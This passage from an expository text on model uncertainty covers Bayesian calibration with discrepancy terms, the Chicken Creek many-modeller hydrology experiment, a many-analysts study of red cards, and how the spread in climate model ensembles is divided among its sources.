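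O'Hagan's second example is an object that heats up in a hot medium and then cools as the medium cools. The simulator assumes exponential cooling, but the true cooling follows another curve. The simulator fitted to 91 readings from early in the heating estimated the peak temperature at 19.4, with a standard deviation of 1.6, when the true peak was 12.2. Readings over a longer period gave 11.9 for the peak but worsened the estimate of the initial heating rate, which came out at 12.8 instead of 10. The cooling parameter doesn't appear in the true equation, so O'Hagan had to define its "true" value from the slope of the real curve at one chosen point. When a simulator's structure is wrong, a parameter may need to be defined in this way before its estimate can be checked.

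Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan then added a discrepancy term with a zero-mean Gaussian process prior to the machine's straight line. The posterior for β became much wider and no longer concentrated around a wrong value as data accumulated, but it still missed the true value of 0.65. Predictions of the work done at an effort of 1.5, inside the range of the data, were accurate and improved with more observations. More observations did not improve the prediction at an effort of 6, because all of them came from efforts below 4. That prediction was acceptable, but predictions got worse at higher efforts.

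### Why the data cannot separate the two

O'Hagan's explanation takes one line of algebra. For any value of θ, the discrepancy

δ(x) = reality(x) − simulator(x, θ)

makes the corrected simulator match reality exactly. The machine shows how different these equally good explanations can be:

| Efficiency β | δ at effort 1 | δ at effort 2 | δ at effort 4 | βx at effort 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.17 | 0.28 | 0.37 | 2.7 |
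| 0.55 | 0.07 | 0.08 | −0.03 | 3.3 |
| 0.65 | −0.03 | −0.12 | −0.43 | 3.9 |

All three rows give the same work at efforts of 1, 2 and 4. Unlimited data between 0 and 4 would determine the sum βx + δ(x) there, but not how it splits between the two terms. The split depends on the prior, and a zero-mean prior favours the small discrepancies in the middle row over the true ones in the bottom row. Far from the data, δ returns to its prior mean of zero, so the prediction returns to βx. The true work at an effort of 6 is 3.0.

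A kitchen scale gives a case simple enough to solve exactly. Suppose every reading is the true weight θ plus a constant offset δ plus independent noise with standard deviation σ. If the prior for θ is flat and the prior for δ is normal with mean zero and standard deviation s, the posterior variance of θ after n readings is

s² + σ²/n

More readings reduce the uncertainty from noise but not the uncertainty from the offset. With s = 5 grams and σ = 10 grams, the posterior standard deviation is 5.1 grams after 100 readings and 5.0 after 10,000. An analyst who left out the offset would report 1 gram and 0.1 grams. If the scale reads 8 grams too high, that analyst's estimate after 10,000 readings is 80 standard deviations from the truth, while the analyst who included the offset has an interval that contains it. But the data have taught that analyst nothing about the offset, and the width of the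 interval comes almost entirely from the guess of 5 grams.

Repeated measurements show how much of the total error is noise, because readings taken under identical conditions differ only through noise. According to the *Discussion* of formal assessment in the documentation for the mogp-emulator software package, a welding experiment with ten repeats at each of 12 settings should give fairly precise estimates of both the noise variance and the discrepancy's covariance. Another of its examples has 11 observations, and the estimates there should be imprecise unless the prior information is precise and reliable. But even if the noise were known exactly, the machine's three rows would remain equally good.

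### What the analyst has to know about friction

Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan recovered the true efficiency only after they put realistic knowledge about friction into the prior. They required the discrepancy to have a value and slope of zero at zero effort, and to be decreasing at efforts of 0.5 and 1.5. These constraints mean that a machine does no work without effort, loses almost nothing to friction when it barely moves, and loses more as the effort rises.

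The requirement about the slope at zero does much of the work. Differentiating reality = βx + δ(x) at zero effort gives

slope of reality at 0 = β + δ′(0)

If δ′(0) is zero, β equals the slope of the true curve at the origin, which observations at low effort can estimate. Any error in the assumed value of δ′(0) produces an equal error in the estimate of β. If the machine also lost 5% of its work at every effort, however small, the slope at the origin would be about 0.62. With more data, the same analysis would then estimate β as closer to 0.62 and with less uncertainty, and its fit to the data would not reveal the mistake.

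The invented toxin from the earlier sections is a harder case. The regulator could write the risk as β × dose + δ(dose) and set δ to zero at a dose of zero, because the toxin can't cause illness at that dose. At very low doses, each unit then adds a risk of β + δ′(0). Setting δ′(0) to zero would mean assuming that the straight line is right at low doses, which is the point in dispute. A threshold requires δ′(0) = −0.003, and the repair mechanism requires +0.006. An engineer has reasons to expect little friction in a slow machine, but the regulator has no comparable knowledge about the toxin.

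Forecasting beyond the range of the data requires knowing something about δ there. Knowing the true β is not enough, and can make the uncorrected simulator's forecasts worse. At an effort of 6, where the true work is 3.0 units, the uncorrected simulator predicts 3.9 with the true efficiency and 3.4 with the wrong value of 0.565. Suppose an engineer knew the true curve up to an effort of 4, and also knew that friction losses keep growing and that extra effort never reduces the work done. The engineer could then conclude that the work at 6 lies between 2.17 and 3.47. To narrow that range, the engineer would need to know how fast the losses grow.

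### A potassium channel and a falling object

In a second experiment in their heart-cell study, Lei and colleagues compared several forms of the correction. They used one model to simulate the current through a potassium channel under a wave-like voltage pattern, and fitted two other models, which connect the channel's open and closed states differently, to that current. They then predicted the current under a staircase pattern and a series of heartbeat-like pulses.

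The study compared four descriptions of the error. The first assumed independent noise and no discrepancy. Two others modelled the discrepancy as a Gaussian process, one depending on time and the other on the voltage and the probability that the channel is open. The last allowed successive errors to be correlated but did not correct the average prediction. The table gives the root-mean-square error for the simpler fitted model, which has nine parameters. The simulated measurement noise had a standard deviation of 25 in the same units.

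| Description of the error | Wave (fitted) | Staircase | Heartbeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent noise | 39.4 | 68.1 | 59.6 |
| Discrepancy depends on time | 25.7 | 109.4 | 90.4 |
| Discrepancy depends on voltage and channel state | 29.3 | 76.6 | 61.3 |
| Correlated errors | 45.0 | 104.9 | 85.7 |

The time-based correction fitted the wave almost to the noise level but had the largest errors on the staircase, because it repeated the timing of the wave's errors under a voltage that changed in a completely different way. The correction based on voltage and channel state transferred much better, since similar physical conditions recur in all three experiments. It still did not predict better than the model with no discrepancy term. For the other fitted model, which has 13 parameters, this correction gave the best predictions of both new patterns, but made it unclear which part of the prediction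 came from the equations.

The correction term helped more with the stated uncertainty. When Lei and colleagues scored the whole predicted distribution for the simpler model on the staircase, independent noise scored worst and the last two descriptions in the table scored best. All four descriptions still gave ranges that were too narrow in parts of the experiments. Choosing the inputs to δ is itself a structural decision, and the good fit of the time-based version would have been a poor basis for that choice.

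In *A Framework for the Bayesian Calibration of Complex and Data-Scarce Models*, Schenk and Romero (2026) estimated gravitational acceleration g from simulated drop tests. Their simulator was the textbook formula for fall time from height h without air resistance, t = √(2h/g), but they generated the data from a different model. Without a discrepancy term, the most probable value of g was about 7.8 m/s², well below the real value of 9.8. The fall times in the data were about 12% longer than the formula gives for the real g, and the calibration fitted them by lowering g. The fitted curve closely matched the data, and the sampling diagnostics were good.

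Adding a discrepancy term δ widened the interval for g enough to include the true value, 9.8. It also reduced the estimated measurement error, because δ accounted for part of the mismatch between the formula and the data. These changes are a useful warning that the formula is incomplete, but they are a weak test of whether the method can find g. The prior confined g to values between 7 and 12, so an interval based on the prior alone would also have included 9.8.

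### The knowledge behind each remedy

Constraining δ works well when the missing effect has a known shape. In a similar exercise, Nuclear TALENT's *The ball-drop model*, students simulate a ball falling with air resistance and fit a model that omits it. A robust estimate of g requires a better-informed discrepancy, for which the notes use a Gaussian process whose behaviour changes over time. Air resistance is zero when the ball is at rest and grows as it speeds up, so the start of the fall gives the cleanest information about g. Students can build this into the prior only if they know that the missing effect depends on speed. Lei and colleagues caution that such knowledge is unavailable in many realistic problems.

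Another remedy is to measure several outputs that depend on the same parameters. The ball-drop exercise records height, velocity and acceleration, and a value of g that fits one may require an implausible discrepancy in another. *Posterior Geometry and Identifiability in Multi-Response Bayesian Calibration* (van Beek, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) found in simulations that additional outputs constrained the parameters in complementary ways. Estimating the noise of each output could make the results less overconfident, but did not necessarily identify the parameters any better.

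The analyst needs to know how the discrepancies in the outputs are related. Weighing an object on two scales with independent offsets of typically 5 grams lowers the limit on the error from 5 grams to about 3.5. If the manufacturer set both scales with the same faulty reference weight, the second scale does not reduce the error, just as averaging models does not remove an error they share. Schenk and Romero's software treats the outputs as unrelated, which they acknowledge is a strong assumption.

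Discrepancy terms can also go inside the simulator. Mark Strong and Jeremy Oakley developed this approach for models that health services use to decide which treatments to fund. A modeller splits the calculation into intermediate quantities, such as the number of patients who stop taking a drug, and adds a discrepancy to each one that the equations may get wrong. A doctor may be able to judge the possible error in the number of patients who stop, but would struggle to do the same for the total cost of a programme over 30 years. The modeller can then see which discrepancies affect the decision and improve those parts of the model first. The method requires an expert judgment for every intermediate quantity, and judgments about which errors are correlated. A missing mechanism that affects the output without changing any intermediate quantity still needs its own term.

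For models that evolve over time, Lei and colleagues describe adding the term to the differential equations, so that an error at one moment affects everything that follows. They note that this may correct the model more naturally than adjusting its final output, but makes the computation harder. They found only two published papers that dealt explicitly with discrepancy in models of the heart's electrical activity. In both, the rates at which ion channels open and close are flexible functions of voltage.

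A modeller can also estimate how large the discrepancy might be by varying things that the simulator normally holds fixed, such as its external inputs or a constant that might really drift, and recording how much the output changes. The results give a rough size for the errors from known approximations, and the modeller adds an allowance for everything else. The modeller therefore has to know which approximations are doubtful and how much to vary them. If the engineer let the machine's efficiency vary by 10% around 0.65, the predicted work at an effort of 6 would range from 3.5 to 4.3. The true value is 23% below the central prediction, so it would fall outside this range.

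Lei and colleagues tried a more cautious alternative on the heart model whose drug prediction had failed badly. They kept every parameter setting that fit the data within a chosen tolerance, rather than searching for the best fit. The predictions from the resulting 1,079 settings varied widely and included the drug's true effect. Only 70 settings predicted that effect well, and the original data gave no way to identify them. The method requires less knowledge than a full prior for δ, since the modeller has to supply only the tolerance.

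### Limits of tests with a known truth

Simulated data are valuable here because the error in a parameter can be measured only when its true value is known. Lei and colleagues strongly recommend that modellers generate data from several structures and check whether their methods recover the right answers. A method that fails to recover the efficiency of a simple machine cannot be relied on to find the parameters of a heart cell.

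Success is harder to interpret because Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan knew the friction curve when they chose constraints for δ, and all of their constraints were true. An analyst with a real machine might choose false ones. The tests therefore show what modellers can achieve with true constraints, but not how often they know enough to choose them.

The simulated gaps between model and truth may also be smaller or simpler than real ones. Lei and colleagues point out that a model fitted to real data may lack whole currents, though the model they fitted to the simulated heart cell did not. Their simulated noise was independent between readings, whereas instruments often produce errors that look like a smooth discrepancy. A researcher who writes both the simulator and the true process can test only for omissions they have thought of.

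## Experiments in which many teams model the same problem

Giving many modellers the same real problem avoids a weakness of simulated tests, because none of the modellers wrote the process that produced the data. They receive the same information, so the differences between their results come from their own choices. If someone has measured the outcome and withheld it from them, the experiment also shows how far off each modeller was.

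### An artificial catchment with a hidden flow record

Hydrologists ran such an experiment at Chicken Creek, an artificial catchment in a mining area in north-eastern Germany. A catchment is an area of land that drains to a single outlet. The company Vattenfall built this one in 2005 by spreading two to three metres of sand over a layer of nearly watertight clay. It covers six hectares and slopes down to a small lake. Just above the lake, a buried clay dam funnels groundwater through a narrow gap.

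*Comparative predictions of discharge from an artificial catchment (Chicken Creek)* (Holländer, Blume and colleagues, 2009) describes the first stage. Ten groups, each with a different model, predicted the catchment's discharge, the water that flows out of it, over three years. They received maps of the surface and the clay, the soil texture, weather records, the initial groundwater levels, the yearly plant cover and an aerial photograph. They did not receive the discharge measurements, and none visited the site before making a prediction. The organisers had hoped that the predictions would converge for such a simple catchment.

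In the second year, the catchment discharged 105 mm of water, measured as a depth over its whole area. The predictions ranged from 19 to 346 mm. Eight of the ten were too high, and their average was nearly twice the measured figure.

Most of the groups had made the same structural mistake. In their models, rain soaked into the sand and seeped slowly underground to the lake, but a crust had formed on the bare sand, and much of the rain ran off over the surface and cut gullies that were clearly visible in the aerial photograph.

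### Equations, parameter values and readings of the site

Groups that used the same equation still made very different predictions. Eight groups used the Penman–Monteith equation to calculate potential evapotranspiration, the amount of water that would evaporate from soil and plants if the supply were unlimited. The six that reported a figure for the second year gave values from 139 to 713 mm. Holländer and colleagues attribute the differences to the groups' parameter values. The models Catflow and HYDRUS-2D both used the Richards equation for flow through soil and treated the catchment as a single slope. Yet the Catflow user predicted a discharge of 262 mm, while the HYDRUS-2D group's six scenarios gave between 19 and 67 mm.

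Every group had to consider the hydraulic conductivity of the sand, which describes how fast water passes through it when it is saturated. The groups arrived at values between 50 and 417 mm per hour from the same soil data. Three groups that used the same published method got 50, 61 and 75. The modeller with the highest value had raised the estimate, believing that field measurements are usually too low. However, the models with the highest and lowest conductivity predicted similar discharges, 238 and 259 mm, partly because the model with the highest conductivity also removed a fifth of all rain before it reached the ground.

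The groups also interpreted the site differently. Two of them compared the estimated conductivity with the rainfall records and found that the sand could absorb water faster than the heaviest rain fell. They concluded that surface runoff would rarely occur, which would have been reasonable for sand without a crust. Another group noticed the gullies and suspected that surface runoff mattered, but could not reconcile this with such permeable soil.

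Only the user of CoupModel made surface runoff the main source of discharge. This was the right mechanism, but the model predicted just 27 mm in the second year, about a quarter of the measured amount. Its soil parameters came from Swedish sands and kept water near the surface, where most of it evaporated.

The groundwater data also pointed to the catchment's initial state. The sand had been dry when machines dumped it, so the catchment began with no groundwater and filled up over the following years. Only the user of the SIMULAT model took account of this. Several other modellers ran their models repeatedly until the water level settled, which is a sensible way to start a model of an old, stable catchment. SIMULAT was the only model that stored more water underground in the first year, as the real catchment did, but it predicted a discharge of 339 mm in the second year.

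Holländer and colleagues concluded that the choice of modeller matters more than hydrologists had thought, and the choice of method less. The experiment only partly supports this. Every group used its own model, so we don't know what another modeller would have done with Catflow, or what the Catflow user would have done with SIMULAT. A better test of the modeller's influence is to vary a model's set-up without changing its equations. *Subjective modeling decisions can significantly impact the simulation of flood and drought events* did this for a Swiss river basin, varying the model's spatial resolution, the spatial detail of the weather data, the calibration period and the measure of fit. Simulated floods depended mainly on the measure of fit, and simulated droughts on the calibration period.

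### A site visit without new data

Holländer, Bormann and colleagues (2014), in *Impact of modellers' decisions on hydrological a priori predictions*, report two further stages. In December 2008 the modellers met at a workshop, compared their assumptions and visited the catchment, although two of them did not see it until the following spring. They then made a second prediction without new data. For a third prediction, they could choose from a list of additional measurements. The table gives their predicted discharge for the second year in millimetres. A dash marks a missing or incomplete prediction.

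| Model | First prediction | After the visit | With more data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catflow | 262 | – | 255 |
| CMF | 238 | 109 | – |
| CoupModel | 27 | 179 | – |
| Hill-Vi, later MIKE SHE | 346 | 103 | 155 |
| HYDRUS-2D | 19–67 | – | – |
| NetThales | 259 | 104 | 192 |
| SIMULAT | 339 | 269 | 291 |
| SWAT | 145 | 148 | 47 |
| Topmodel | 171 | 99 | 146 |
| WaSiM-ETH (Richards version) | 162 | 327 | 244 |
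| WaSiM-ETH (Topmodel version) | – | 221 | – |
| Measured | 105 | 105 | 105 |

Eight modellers made both the first two predictions. Their average error fell from about 125 to 65 mm, and four of them came within 6 mm of the measured discharge. Most of the changes behind this improvement were structural. Modellers added a crust to the soil, represented the buried dam or started the simulation with dry ground. One replaced Hill-Vi with MIKE SHE because Hill-Vi could not represent the crust or the dam's effect without major reprogramming.

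The modellers agreed that there was a crust but disagreed about how much water passed through it. Their values for its conductivity ranged from 0.06 to 20 mm per hour, a factor of more than 300. The Richards version of WaSiM-ETH had the highest value, and its predicted discharge rose from 162 to 327 mm, much further from the measured figure.

Knowledge of the outcome may also explain part of the improvement. The organisers withheld the discharge record, but most of the modellers were co-authors of the 2009 paper, which gives the measured annual totals. The Hill-Vi user had preliminary information about the size of the discharge. All but one of the modellers used findings from the 2009 paper in their second prediction. The exception, the NetThales user, improved from 259 to 104 mm, but was also a co-author.

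Predictions of daily flow improved less. A model can predict the annual total correctly but get the timing of the flow within the year wrong. For the second year, daily predictions improved in five models and worsened in four.

### More measurements, and one influential parameter

For the third prediction, the organisers offered measurements of conductivity, infiltration, soil moisture, vegetation and weather, each at a nominal price. The seven remaining modellers chose data worth between €1,160 and €32,540. Six had also made a complete second prediction, and five of these six now predicted a total for the second year that was further from the measured one. Their average error rose from 73 to 94 mm. Daily predictions for the first two years improved on average, but modellers who chose more expensive data did not improve more.

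At this stage, SIMULAT's ability to predict a flood depended largely on a single parameter, the conductivity of the crust that had been added to the model's structure. After looking at the infiltration tests, the model's user raised this conductivity from 2.1 to 11.6 mm per hour. Surface runoff fell from 79% to 22% of the discharge, while the total annual discharge changed only from 269 to 291 mm. On 27 May 2007, the day of a large storm, the catchment discharged 897 cubic metres. SIMULAT predicted 1,433 before the change and 106 after it.

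Averaging the models' predictions helped in estimating the mean flow but not the lowest and highest flows. The mean of all the predictions was 24.2 cubic metres a day, close to the measured 21.8. On days with little flow, the average prediction was too high, and on the wettest days it was as low as two-fifths of the true flow. These figures leave out a sudden snowmelt in January 2006 that all the models had missed in the first stage, including the four that simulated snow.

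### Whether experience narrowed the differences

Holländer and colleagues scored each modeller's experience out of 15, based on the years they had spent modelling, the number of models and regions they knew, and their familiarity with the model they were using. Scores ranged from 4 to 12. The CoupModel user, who had acted on the evidence of the gullies, scored highest.

Overall, though, the more experienced modellers were not more accurate in the first stage. Among the nine with both an experience score and a single first prediction for the second year, the four who scored 11 or 12 missed the measured discharge by 133 mm on average, and the other five by 126 mm. The smallest error, 40 mm, came from the SWAT user, who had deliberately kept the default settings of a model designed for much larger catchments. That was probably luck, since the prediction made with more data was 58 mm too low.

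Nine predictions are too few to show that experience is useless, and Holländer and colleagues still regard it as indispensable. But this catchment was new to all the modellers, and experience with mature catchments may have misled them when it made them assume that the ground was already full of water.

Experience could also help in a way the score does not capture. In the NetThales group's first run, 70% of the rain became discharge. The modellers knew that the figure in that part of Germany was usually below 30%, so they deepened the model's root zone until the predicted figure fell to about 50%. The measured figure for the second year was 19%. Their regional knowledge moved the prediction closer to the measurement, but they did this by adjusting roots in a catchment with hardly any plants, and they left out the crust.

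Discussion probably did more than individual experience to bring the modellers closer to agreement. Holländer and colleagues found that experience made much less difference to the second prediction than to the first. They think this is because the workshop and the site visit had given everyone a similar view of the site. For the eight modellers who made both predictions, the standard deviation of the predicted discharge fell from about 107 to 87 mm, so large differences remained.

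### Habit in the choice of model

Most of the Chicken Creek modellers picked a model they had used before. Their most common reasons were that it was available and familiar, and that they had no time or money for anything else. Addor and Melsen looked for the same pattern in published research in *Legacy, rather than adequacy, drives the selection of hydrological models* (2018). They searched the abstracts of 1,529 papers that mentioned at least one of seven models of how rainfall becomes river flow, and assigned each paper to its first author's institute.

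Among the 50 institutes with at least five papers, each institute's most-used model accounted for an average of 74% of its papers. The figure was 92% at the University of Washington and 100% at Lancaster University in Britain. Addor and Melsen compare the average with the 14% that each model would receive if institutes used all seven equally. That comparison exaggerates the effect, because an institute that chose models at random would still use some more than others. If it published five papers, its most-used model would account for about 40% of them on average. The figure expected by chance is probably somewhat higher, since three of the models make up 78% of the abstracts, but 74% is still well above it.

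A study's purpose was a much weaker predictor of which model it used. Addor and Melsen searched the abstracts for words describing the variable of interest, the landscape, and the scale in time and space. They found some differences; for example, hydrologists used the Sacramento model more for floods than for droughts. But five of the seven models appeared in studies of both tropical and alpine regions, and nearly all of them were used at every scale from a single catchment to the globe.

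Addor and Melsen say that these results do not show that hydrologists use the wrong models. The seven models are fairly similar, so several of them may be adequate for the same task. A team that has used one model for years can set it up quickly and recognise a suspicious result. The model a team habitually uses can also be a suitable one, because most of the studies concerned the first author's own country. For instance, the developers of a Scandinavian model are likely to have taken care to represent snow well, so a Swedish institute has good reason to keep using it.

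Modellers who choose a model out of habit risk fixing its structure before they have looked at the particular problem. A survey that Addor and Melsen cite asked 45 model users why they had chosen their model. The most common reason, given by 28%, was that it captured all the physical processes their project needed, but they were not asked how they knew this. At Chicken Creek, three of the first ten models could not represent frozen soil or snow. Choosing HYDRUS-2D excluded surface runoff, the main process, so its users had to add runoff from outside the model.

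### Twenty-nine analyses of red cards

Similar differences occur in statistics, where the structure is usually a regression equation instead of a physical mechanism. Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018), in *Many analysts, one data set*, gave 29 teams the same data and asked whether football referees are more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned ones. The teams expressed their results as odds ratios, where 1 means no difference and 2 means the odds of a red card are twice as high for dark-skinned players. The estimates ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31. Twenty teams found statistically significantly higher odds for dark-skinned players, and nine did not.

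Many of the teams' choices were structural, such as whether the equation should include a player's position or league, and whether it should allow for some referees being stricter than others.

A standard error leaves out most of this disagreement. Write the estimate of team i as

estimateᵢ = true value + e + dᵢ

where e is the error from having a limited sample of matches and dᵢ is the error from the team's own choices. Because all the teams use the same sample, e is roughly the same for each of them, and the spread between teams comes mainly from dᵢ. The standard error that a team reports describes only e. If e and dᵢ are independent and have equal standard deviations, the total uncertainty is √2 times the reported one, or about 41% larger. Data on more matches would shrink e but would not bring the teams together, since each estimate would settle on the pseudo-true value of its own model.

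Silberzahn and colleagues found that peer ratings of the analyses' quality did not account for the variation in the results. They concluded that such variation may be hard to avoid "even by experts with honest intentions".

### Unclear questions and missing knowledge

Some of the spread may arise because the teams answered different questions. Suppose, in an invented league, that defenders get more red cards than attackers and that dark-skinned players are more often defenders:

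| | Share who are defenders | Red cards per 1,000 defender matches | Red cards per 1,000 attacker matches | Overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light-skinned players | 40% | 6.0 | 2.0 | 3.60 |
| Dark-skinned players | 60% | 6.6 | 2.2 | 4.84 |

An analyst who compares all the players finds a ratio of 1.34, while one who compares players in the same position finds 1.10. Both are correct, because the first ratio describes the total difference in red cards and the second comes closer to how referees treat players in similar situations. A more precise question would bring the two figures together, whereas better statistical judgment alone would not.

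This objection means that a wide range of estimates can't be read directly as a measure of error. But someone still has to decide which comparison matters, which requires knowledge of the subject. A referees' association investigating bias would want a different figure from a club that wants to know how often its players will be suspended. If the organisers of an experiment specify the comparison, they make a structural choice for all the teams.

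At Chicken Creek, the groups' first predictions for the second year differed by a factor of more than ten. A vague question cannot explain this spread, because the groups had to predict a physical quantity for a known place and period, and instruments recorded the outcome.

Better judgment could have removed some of that error. The original data included the photograph of the gullies and the record of the dry ground, and most of the modellers changed their assumptions once they had seen the site and talked to each other. But a careful modeller could not have worked out from the photograph how much rain the crust let through, and the infiltration tests moved SIMULAT's prediction for the May storm from far too high to far too low.

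Agreement would not have been a reliable sign of success either, since nearly all the groups agreed before the visit that rain would sink into the sand.

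## The record of model ensembles in climate and epidemic forecasting

The Chicken Creek modellers made three sets of predictions for one small catchment. Climate scientists have compared their models in coordinated projects for about three decades, and during recent epidemics American forecasters submitted rival predictions every week. These comparisons use two kinds of ensemble. In a perturbed-parameter ensemble, researchers run one model many times with different parameter values. In a multi-model ensemble, they collect results from different groups' models, which usually differ in structure.

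### One climate model with many settings

A global climate model divides the atmosphere into boxes that may be hundreds of kilometres wide. Clouds are much smaller, so the model represents their average effect with simplified formulas. These formulas contain parameters that scientists cannot measure accurately, such as how quickly ice falls out of a cloud.

In 2004 a team at the Hadley Centre, the climate research arm of Britain's Met Office, tested how much the parameters of its climate model affect predicted warming. The model had about 100 parameters, and experts picked 29 that control important processes. The team changed these one at a time, which gave 53 versions of the model, and calculated each version's climate sensitivity, the eventual global warming if carbon dioxide in the air doubles. Assuming that the effects of the changes add up, they then estimated the sensitivity of four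 million combinations. The central 90% of the estimates ran from 1.9 to 5.3°C. When the team gave more weight to versions that simulated today's climate well, the range became 2.4 to 5.4°C. They described the range of predictions as a lower limit on the uncertainty, because every version had the same structure.

In 2005, Stainforth, Aina and colleagues reported a much larger experiment in *Uncertainty in predictions of the climate response to rising levels*. The climateprediction.net project ran a version of the same atmospheric model on volunteers' home computers. They varied six parameters that affect clouds and rain, several at a time, and analysed 2,578 simulations. After removing unstable runs and averaging those that differed only in their starting state, they had about 400 versions of the model. The sensitivities ranged from 1.9 to 11.5°C. Most were near 3.4°C, the value for the standard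 settings, but 4.2% were above 8°C.

A formula helps to explain the long upper tail. Climate sensitivity is approximately

S = F / λ

where F is the extra heating from doubled carbon dioxide, about 3.7 watts per square metre, and λ is the extra heat the planet loses for each degree of warming. If λ is 1.1, the sensitivity is 3.4°C. Raising λ by 0.4 lowers the sensitivity by only 0.9°C, but lowering λ by 0.4 raises it by 1.9°C. Stainforth and colleagues also checked whether they could predict the effect of several changes by adding up their separate effects on λ. The sums systematically underestimated the sensitivity, so the Hadley Centre's shortcut probably made high values look less likely than they were in the model.

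Stainforth and colleagues compared each version with measurements of temperature, air pressure, rainfall and two kinds of heat flow between sea and air, but this did not settle which versions to believe. Even the versions with extreme sensitivities had overall errors no larger than those of other leading climate models. The shape of the distribution of sensitivities also depended on which parameters the team had varied. Without changes to the entrainment coefficient, which controls how much surrounding air mixes into rising clouds, no version had a sensitivity above 8°C. The team therefore declined to turn its results into a probability distribution.

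This experiment suggests that parametric uncertainty can be a serious problem. One model structure produced a range of sensitivities more than twice as wide as that among the different models in the 2001 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. However, the entrainment coefficient stands in for cloud physics that the model leaves out, and its limits came from experts' opinions. Its uncertainty is parametric in form but comes largely from a structural simplification.

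An ensemble can also produce a wide range for one output without covering what models with other structures would do. *Climate model genealogy* (Masson and Knutti, 2011) grouped models by how their simulated temperature or rainfall varied over space and time. A perturbed-parameter ensemble of one model grouped separately from the structurally different models. Changing the parameters altered the simulated climate but did not make it resemble that of a model with a different structure.

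### Dividing the spread among three sources

The main multi-model climate ensembles come from the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP), in which modelling centres around the world run the same experiments. Each centre simulates the future climate under several greenhouse gas emissions scenarios.

Hawkins and Sutton (2009), in *The Potential to Narrow Uncertainty in Regional Climate Predictions*, used 15 models and three scenarios from CMIP's third phase to work out where the spread in projected temperature comes from. They divided the total variance T into three parts:

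T = M + I + S

M is the variance between models given the same emissions, I is the variance from natural fluctuations of the climate, and S is the variance between emissions scenarios. I was estimated by fitting a smooth curve to each simulation and treating departures from it as natural fluctuations.

In an invented example, two models project warming by 2090 of 1.6 and 2.4°C under low emissions, and 3.4 and 5.0°C under high emissions. The scenario averages are 2.0 and 4.2°C, each 1.1°C from their midpoint, so the scenario variance S is 1.1², or 1.21. Under high emissions each model is 0.8°C from the average, so the model variance M is 0.64. If natural fluctuations have a standard deviation of 0.1°C, their variance I is 0.01. The scenarios then account for 65% of the total variance and the models for 34%. Adding a middle scenario with an average of 3.1°C would lower the scenarios' share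 to 55% and raise the models' share to 44% without adding any knowledge about the climate or the models.

Hawkins and Sutton found that how much each source contributes to the uncertainty in climate forecasts depends on how far ahead the forecast extends. For the next decade, natural fluctuations account for 40–60% of the variance in most regions. Four decades ahead, differences between models are the largest source over almost the whole globe, and near the poles they account for more than 70% of the variance. By the ninth decade, the emissions scenario matters most, except at high latitudes. Hawkins and Sutton argued that research could reduce much of the uncertainty about the next few decades, because that uncertainty comes mainly from the models and from natural fluctuations. They acknowledged that their 15 models did not appear to cover every possibility consistent with the observed climate.

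Their method can count a slow natural fluctuation as part of a model's response to greenhouse gases, because the smooth curve follows it like a trend. Lehner, Deser and colleagues measured this error in *Partitioning climate projection uncertainty with multiple large ensembles and CMIP5/6* (2020). They used seven models, each run by its builders between 16 and 100 times from different starting states. Averaging the runs of one model removes most of the natural fluctuations. To test the old method, they applied it to runs of a single model as if they came from different models. The variance between models should then have been zero, but at its peak it made up between 10% and 50% of the total for temperatures over the British Isles, and about 10% for global temperature. Some of the apparent difference between models in regional climate was therefore natural fluctuation.

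Lehner and colleagues also compared 28 models from CMIP's fifth phase with 21 from its sixth. The table gives the percentage of the variance in local temperature that comes from differences between models and from emissions scenarios, averaged over the globe. The rest comes from natural fluctuations.

| Decade | Models, phase 5 | Scenarios, phase 5 | Models, phase 6 | Scenarios, phase 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
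| 2015–2024 | 14 | 31 | 40 | 2 |
| 2045–2054 | 26 | 65 | 65 | 26 |
| 2085–2094 | 24 | 74 | 45 | 54 |

Part of the change is an artefact of when the scenarios diverge. Those in the fifth phase diverge after 2005 and those in the sixth after 2014, so the newer scenarios have had less time to separate by any given decade. But the newer models also differed more from one another in absolute terms, which is the opposite of what Hawkins and Sutton had hoped for.

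None of these calculations separates structural from parametric uncertainty. Each centre chooses its own equations and then adjusts its own parameters, so M contains the effects of both. Separating them would require a perturbed-parameter ensemble for each of many models, and Lehner and colleagues note that CMIP does not have these. The partition therefore can't show how much of the large model uncertainty in projections for the 2050s comes from the models' equations.

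### Climate models with shared ancestors

M also leaves out any error that all the models share. CMIP accepts models from every centre with the resources and interest to take part, and nobody selects them to represent the range of plausible structures. Climate scientists call the result an "ensemble of opportunity".

Many of the models are related. Masson and Knutti found strong similarities between models from the same institution, between models that used versions of the same atmospheric component, and between successive versions of one model. They concluded that treating the models as independent is unjustified. Knutti, Masson and Gettelman extended this analysis to CMIP's fifth phase in 2013. Julien Boé later counted the components that models share and found that even one identical component, such as the ocean or sea-ice model, made two models' results measurably closer (described in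 Abramowitz, Herger and colleagues, *Model dependence in multi-model climate ensembles*, 2019).

*Climate Model Code Genealogy and Its Relation to Climate Feedbacks and Sensitivity* (Kuma, 2023) traces the code history of 167 models, 114 of which took part in CMIP, and identifies 12 main families. Models in the same family often have similar climate properties. This suggests that counting models greatly overstates the amount of separate evidence, as the formula for correlated errors would predict. The number of families isn't a count of independent models either, because members of a family can still differ and separate families can make the same mistake.

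Shared code is sometimes a good sign. All climate models should use the same laws of fluid motion, because physicists have tested them thoroughly. Abramowitz and colleagues argue that independence between models is valuable where observations leave room for doubt, as with the formulas for clouds. Even there, independence is hard to judge from a model's output, because different mechanisms can produce the same temperature, a problem Beven calls equifinality.

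Researchers have proposed several ways to correct for similarity between models. One is to measure how similar the models' outputs are and reduce the influence of near-duplicates, as Sanderson, Knutti and Caldwell set out to do in *A Representative Democracy to reduce interdependency in a multi-model ensemble*. Another is to weight by family. In a hypothetical ensemble of ten models, six come from one family and have a climate sensitivity of 4.5°C, while four come from separate families and have a sensitivity of 3.0°C. The plain average is 3.9°C, but giving each of the five families equal weight lowers it to 3.3°C.

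Selecting the models that best match observations can make the problem worse, because several of the best may be near-copies. Abramowitz and colleagues cite work by Nadja Herger in which ensembles chosen only for their members' performance sometimes had less accurate averages than ensembles chosen at random.

### Models that warm too fast

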